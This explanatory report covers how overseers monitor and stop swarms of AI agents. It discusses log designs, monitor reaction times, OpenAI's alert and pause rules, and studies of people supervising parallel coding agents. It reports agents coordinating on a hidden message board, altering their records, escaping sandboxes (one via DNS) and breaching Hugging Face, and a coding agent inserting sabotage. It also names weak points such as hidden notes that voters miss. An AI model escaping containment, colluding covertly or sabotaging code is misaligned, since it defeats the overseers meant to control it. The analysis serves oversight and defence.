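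The messages were a much smaller record. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000, not counting files. A person spending ten seconds on each could look through them in 175 hours. But the agents wrote in a dense private shorthand, and the investigators found individual messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. Even with every message available, they mistook the name of the coordinator, the most important sender, for a phase of some large project, and discovered the mistake only on their third visit.

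How OpenAI selected the transcripts also affected what the investigators could learn. OpenAI found the first set, of about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss an agent that only recruited others or handed out work. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit.

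None of the transcripts gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate the times before they could put events in order. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of it. Agents had also altered some of the records, but the alterations the investigators found were small.

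AI agents did most of the reading. The investigators spent about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, on GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed subagents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. They made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators also could not rule out that the agents were deliberately deceiving them, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

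Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. An overseer of a connected swarm may have to choose between reading the whole record unreliably and reading a tiny part of it carefully.

Both the amount of text and the communication between agents contributed to this difficulty. Thirteen hundred isolated traces of the same length would also have been far too much to read, but an auditor could have chosen 20 of them and reached a sound verdict on each without the others. Here a verdict on one agent could depend on requests, tools and promises from dozens more, so an auditor who carefully read only a few transcripts would have found references to the others that she couldn't explain.

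### Letting agents communicate on purpose

Overseers can remain in control even when agents exchange a large number of messages. Hugging Face ran a sanctioned experiment in November 2026 in which, by its own account, agents exchanged about 175,000 messages and approved one another's changes. That is about two and a half times as many messages as on the unsanctioned board at OpenAI. An operator that expects agents to communicate can decide where they may do so and record their messages from the start, which nobody had done for the OpenAI board.

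Even when agents are permitted to communicate, their approvals may not be independent. Suppose an author and an approving agent each miss 10% of dangerous changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of those changes get past both. If they miss the same changes, 10% get past both, and the second agent's approval makes the changes look checked without catching any more of them.

Messages can make this worse. An approving agent that has read the author's argument for a shortcut may accept the shortcut for the same bad reason. A developer could show the approving agent only the change, as Cursor did with one of its reviewers. An overseer could then use the joint record to check whether the two agents had discussed the change beforehand.

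Developers are also training models to work together. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (kashif, mhassanch and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of training agents to communicate that takes about five hours on two H200 chips and costs roughly $50. A model that learns to cooperate in an approved team might also try to cooperate across runs that are meant to be separate, so relying on the model to keep itself isolated would be unwise. The files, networks and services around it have to prevent contact even when the model attempts it.

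### Shared logs

If instances have to communicate, their developer can at least set up a record before anything goes wrong. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026) proposes a design from Meta in which an agent has to write each action to a log before carrying it out. Entries can be added to the log but not changed.

Suppose an agent is clearing old files from a server. The model proposes a command to delete a folder, and the software logs the command as an intention. One or more separate programs, called voters, read the intention and log their votes. They can also check the agent's history, for instance to see whether it made a backup. Another component counts the votes under a rule that an administrator has set, and logs a decision to go ahead or stop. The last component, the executor, can run the command only after a decision to go ahead has been logged. It logs the result, which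 the model reads before it proposes anything else.

Each component can add only the kinds of entry it has permission to add. For example, a voter might be able to log votes but not decisions. Only the executor runs code written by the model. A developer can put the executor on a separate machine, which makes it harder for that code to interfere with the voting.

Every entry, including messages from people or other agents, has a position in the log and a clock time. The investigators at OpenAI had to reconstruct much of this information afterwards. With logs like these, they could have started from a suspicious action and looked up what the agent had read before it and when.

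Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voting on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. They combined a voter that follows fixed rules with a language model that can override it. On the one target model reported, the pair stopped every unwanted action, while performance on legitimate tasks fell by 3%. Attacks still succeeded 1.4% of the time when they required no action, because the voters had nothing to stop.

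Reading one another's logs also made agents more efficient. A swarm of six did 17% more work with 41% fewer tokens, or about half as many tokens per unit of work, because the agents could avoid repeating one another's work and redivide the remaining tasks. A developer might therefore adopt shared logs to save money, even without caring much about oversight.

However, an agent that reads another's log receives information from it. In a swarm that depends on isolation, this would create the connection the developer is trying to prevent. The overseer should be able to read every log, but each isolated agent should be able to read only its own.

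The experiments don't show how well the design would work against a group like the one at OpenAI. Balakrishnan and colleagues focus mainly on the safety of single agents. Each agent has its own log, so someone still has to combine the logs to see a harm divided among several agents. In the earlier example of the leaked customer list, voters that consult only the acting agent's log could reasonably approve both the copying and the publishing.

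Voters that follow fixed rules can guarantee only what someone has defined. A rule can block every payment above $500, but it is much harder to write one that blocks every request to help another agent cheat. A language model can judge such requests, but it isn't guaranteed to catch them all. It might also be persuaded by what it reads, as the investigators' analysts sometimes seemed to be.

If an agent hides a note to another agent in an ordinary-looking request, the log will contain the request, but a voter may not recognise the note and so not object. The log also may not cover everything a program does after an approved command starts it, so an overseer needs network records too.

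## How quickly overseers can react

A complete log lets an overseer work out what agents did, but she also has to stop them before they do much more. Reaction time is the time from a concerning act to an effective stop. Suppose an agent starts sending customer records to an outside server. A monitor takes 12 minutes to flag the transfer. An engineer then takes 13 minutes to read and understand the alert, three to decide to end the run, and two to shut down both the agent and the script it was using. A monitor that worked twice as fast would have saved only six of the 30 minutes.

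### Delay times rate

Agents keep working throughout this delay:

activity before the stop = rate of activity × (detection + review + decision + stopping)

The table applies this to the speeds in the million-token example.

| Total delay | Tokens from one long trace | Tokens from 1,000 instances | Ten-second episodes finished per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 90,000 | 90 million | 90 |
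| 30 minutes | 180,000 | 180 million | 180 |
| 60 minutes | 360,000 | 360 million | 360 |

The number of instances drives these totals, not the length of each run.

Length matters more when only one instance goes wrong. A short episode ends after 1,000 tokens even if nobody notices the problem, while a long trace can produce another 180,000 tokens in the 30 minutes before an engineer stops it. But if the fault comes from the model and appears in 1% of episodes, a busy system running short episodes in parallel will complete about 1,800 more bad episodes in the same 30 minutes.

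If the swarm runs only once, it finishes in ten seconds, long before the engineer receives the alert. She could still stop the long trace before it generates most of its million tokens.

### Tokens and damage

Token count is only a rough proxy for harm, which depends on what the agents do and whether anyone can reverse it. A model can write 180,000 tokens about a proof without affecting anything outside its transcript, while a command to delete a company's backups might take 20 tokens.

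If an agent uses a tool once every 500 tokens, one long reasoner can take 360 actions during a 30-minute delay, and a thousand parallel instances can take 360,000. The company can restore the old versions of any draft documents the agents edited, but it can't take back emails they sent to customers. Some actions can be reversed only for a while, such as a payment that a bank can recall until the end of the day.

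To prevent irreversible harm, an overseer has to react between the first visible sign of trouble and the harmful act. Long runs sometimes leave enough time for this. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, so if a monitor had flagged its early attempts, an overseer who took 30 minutes to respond could still have stopped it. In a ten-second episode, the sign and the harm are at most ten seconds apart, so only an automatic check can intervene.

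### Before, during or after the action

A check before an action can prevent harm completely, but the agent has to wait for it. Suppose each check takes five seconds. Checking all 2,000 actions in the long trace would add 10,000 seconds and double its running time to about five and a half hours. Checking both actions in a short episode would also double its running time, but only from ten seconds to 20, and few users would mind that wait.

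Checking only irreversible actions causes much less delay. If the long trace has 20 of them, automatic checks add 100 seconds. If a person must approve each one and takes three minutes each time, the approvals add an hour. Approving 20 such actions in the parallel episodes would also take the reviewer an hour, but if each is in a different episode, the other 980 episodes can finish without waiting.

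A developer can also easily have each short episode work on a copy of the files, and release its changes only after a monitor has checked the whole episode. This works well for correcting separate pages of documentation, but less well when the next step depends on the result of the last one, as when an agent has to email a supplier and read the reply.

NDTV Profit describes OpenAI's monitoring of training as asynchronous, meaning that the work continues while the monitor examines it. This avoids slowing the training, but an agent can act before the monitor has finished. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that lower latency could eventually allow OpenAI's March system to check actions before an agent takes them.

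A developer can also block some actions in advance, so overseers don't have to react to them as long as the barrier holds. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from, because a model could get through an undiscovered hole in the barrier.

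Checks during a run suit long traces, because an overseer can stop a long trace partway through. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal coding agents at least every 30 minutes. At that rate, the long trace in the example would receive at least five checks. If the first check revealed a problem, the overseer could stop the trace and prevent more than 80% of the run.

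A ten-second episode would end before any such periodic check. A reviewer can still reject its work afterwards, repair the damage or stop later episodes from repeating the fault. But if the alert takes 15 minutes, the thousand slots will have finished 90,000 episodes, and other agents may have used their results.

### Stopping one copy or all of them

If engineers can save a long trace and resume it later, a 30-minute pause for a false alarm adds 18% to its running time and loses little work. But some actions are dangerous to interrupt. An agent stopped while moving records between two databases might leave half in each, so the engineers may need to let it reach a safe point first.

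Overseers can usually stop a swarm of short episodes by starting no new ones, since those already running will end within ten seconds. If ten seconds is too long, they can cut the episodes off immediately, which wastes about 500,000 tokens on average. More work is lost while the swarm is idle, amounting to 180 million tokens in half an hour.

Halting every copy after every alert would greatly reduce the swarm's output, even with a very accurate monitor. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one episode in 100,000, and each false alarm takes 30 minutes to clear. The busy swarm completes 360,000 episodes an hour, so it would run for about 17 minutes between false alarms and be idle nearly two-thirds of the time. If each alarm halted only the slot that caused it, the swarm would lose less than 0.2% of its capacity. At the same rate per token, a false alarm would interrupt only about one long trace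 in a hundred.

An overseer should decide how many copies of an agent to stop based on what the copies share. If one copy misreads a badly scanned invoice, the others can continue. If it finds a hole in a sandbox that every copy uses, stopping only that copy leaves the hole open to the rest. If it has posted instructions on a shared board, other copies may carry them out after it has stopped. In the last two cases, the overseer should stop every copy that could use the hole or read the message, at least until she has closed the hole or removed the message.

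An overseer can also remove a dangerous ability from all copies without stopping their other work. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited form of code execution, then reviewed each workload separately. Some workloads restarted under the new controls, but others needed further changes, and a significant number of Astra's were still paused on 18 August.

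OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It says the new security standards as a whole caused "great cost and delays", but gives no figure for the pauses. Expense and delay can make a company reluctant to stop everything over one uncertain alert, so it helps to agree beforehand on when to stop.

### OpenAI's response times in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. This target did not include the time needed to reach a verdict or stop an agent.

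In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detected concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the same rule for training runs and evaluations.

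Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, so an agent can't keep running just because reviewers disagree about what it did. But the two periods add up to an hour, in which one long reasoner would write 360,000 tokens and a thousand instances would write 360 million. The true delay could be longer, because the hour starts when the monitoring system flags the activity, not when the agent acts.

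OpenAI responded faster in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Diario TI reports that the model got through using DNS, the system that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started to review it three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

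In eighteen minutes, one instance in the example can write 108,000 tokens. The eighteen minutes also exclude the time from the start of the review to the pause, which these accounts do not give. The September case is good evidence that the monitors can detect a real breach during a run and get a person to look at it quickly. But it is only one case, and OpenAI can't measure its response time for breaches it never noticed.

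By late October, high-priority alerts typically reached OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging was switched on, NDTV Profit reports. Some critical alerts could also pause a workload automatically. Diario TI reports that OpenAI was still building a safeguard to pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

These figures measure different steps, so they do not show a steady improvement from March to October. If a harmful act occurs just after a check, the total delay is 75 minutes: 30 until the next check, 15 to reach the team and 30 to clear the alert. That is less than half the long trace's running time, but long enough for the busy swarm to finish 450,000 episodes.

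The delay can be much longer outside working hours, when OpenAI pages people only for its most advanced training runs. If an alert from another workload arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody sees it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent can keep working for 63 hours unless an automatic pause stops it. At 100 tokens per second, it would write nearly 23 million tokens in that time.

### Replaying the July attack

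OpenAI also tested its strengthened monitors on records of the July attack. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that escape.

The real response was far slower, because OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluations involved. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarises a Reuters timeline in which the first escape attempts began as early as 9 July and the breach of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI employees found clues in internal logs only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

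With a thirty-hour margin, responders would have had more than a day to act even if a live alert had taken five hours instead of 30 minutes. The result therefore depends much less on the monitor's exact speed than on whether it would have recognised the escape at all.

A replay is weaker evidence of how quickly overseers can react than a live detection is. OpenAI strengthened its monitors after investigating the attack, so they may recognise it more easily than a new one. Recorded agents also can't respond to noticing a monitor or to losing contact with an agent that someone has stopped. The replay ended with an alert, so it did not test whether a person would have understood the alert and stopped the right agents.

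A replay of a known attack also does not show how often the same monitors raise false alarms on ordinary work. If staff received hundreds of similar alerts each day, they might not have treated this one as urgent. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. The September detection involved a real alert and a real responder, though it too rests on OpenAI's account.

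The July attack began in evaluations rather than training, so an alert about a similar attack today might reach people only during working hours. Waiting out a weekend could then use up the whole 30-hour margin, unless the alert automatically paused the workload.

### How people watch several agents

People can't read everything even one agent writes, so they have to watch for signs that it needs attention. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 programmers and researchers at their own organisation who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel. Eight typically ran three at once. Ten arranged their windows so they could see every agent at a glance, though the smaller windows made details easy to miss. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.

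In both arrangements, participants reported that they often missed updates after looking away even briefly. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response, and they sometimes returned to an agent to find it had been waiting for an answer. These self-reports don't measure how often people miss changes. Also, a waiting agent mostly wastes time, whereas one doing something harmful may continue without any visible sign that it needs attention.

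Overseers do not always respond, even to a clear warning. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code and reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. A faster alert would not have shortened these developers' reaction time, because they never stopped the agent.

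Long and colleagues built a dashboard to make parallel agents easier to follow. It updates about every 2.5 seconds and highlights agents that have a question, an error or finished work. In a separate test, 16 developers completed short coding tasks with and without the full tool, which also helps people plan work and records each session. With it, they completed work 63% faster and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment, on average.

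The dashboard helped people find the agent that needed attention, but they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. They still had to understand an agent's work before they could correct it. Faster detection may therefore leave the time for review and decision almost unchanged, whether an overseer is watching one long run or a thousand short ones.
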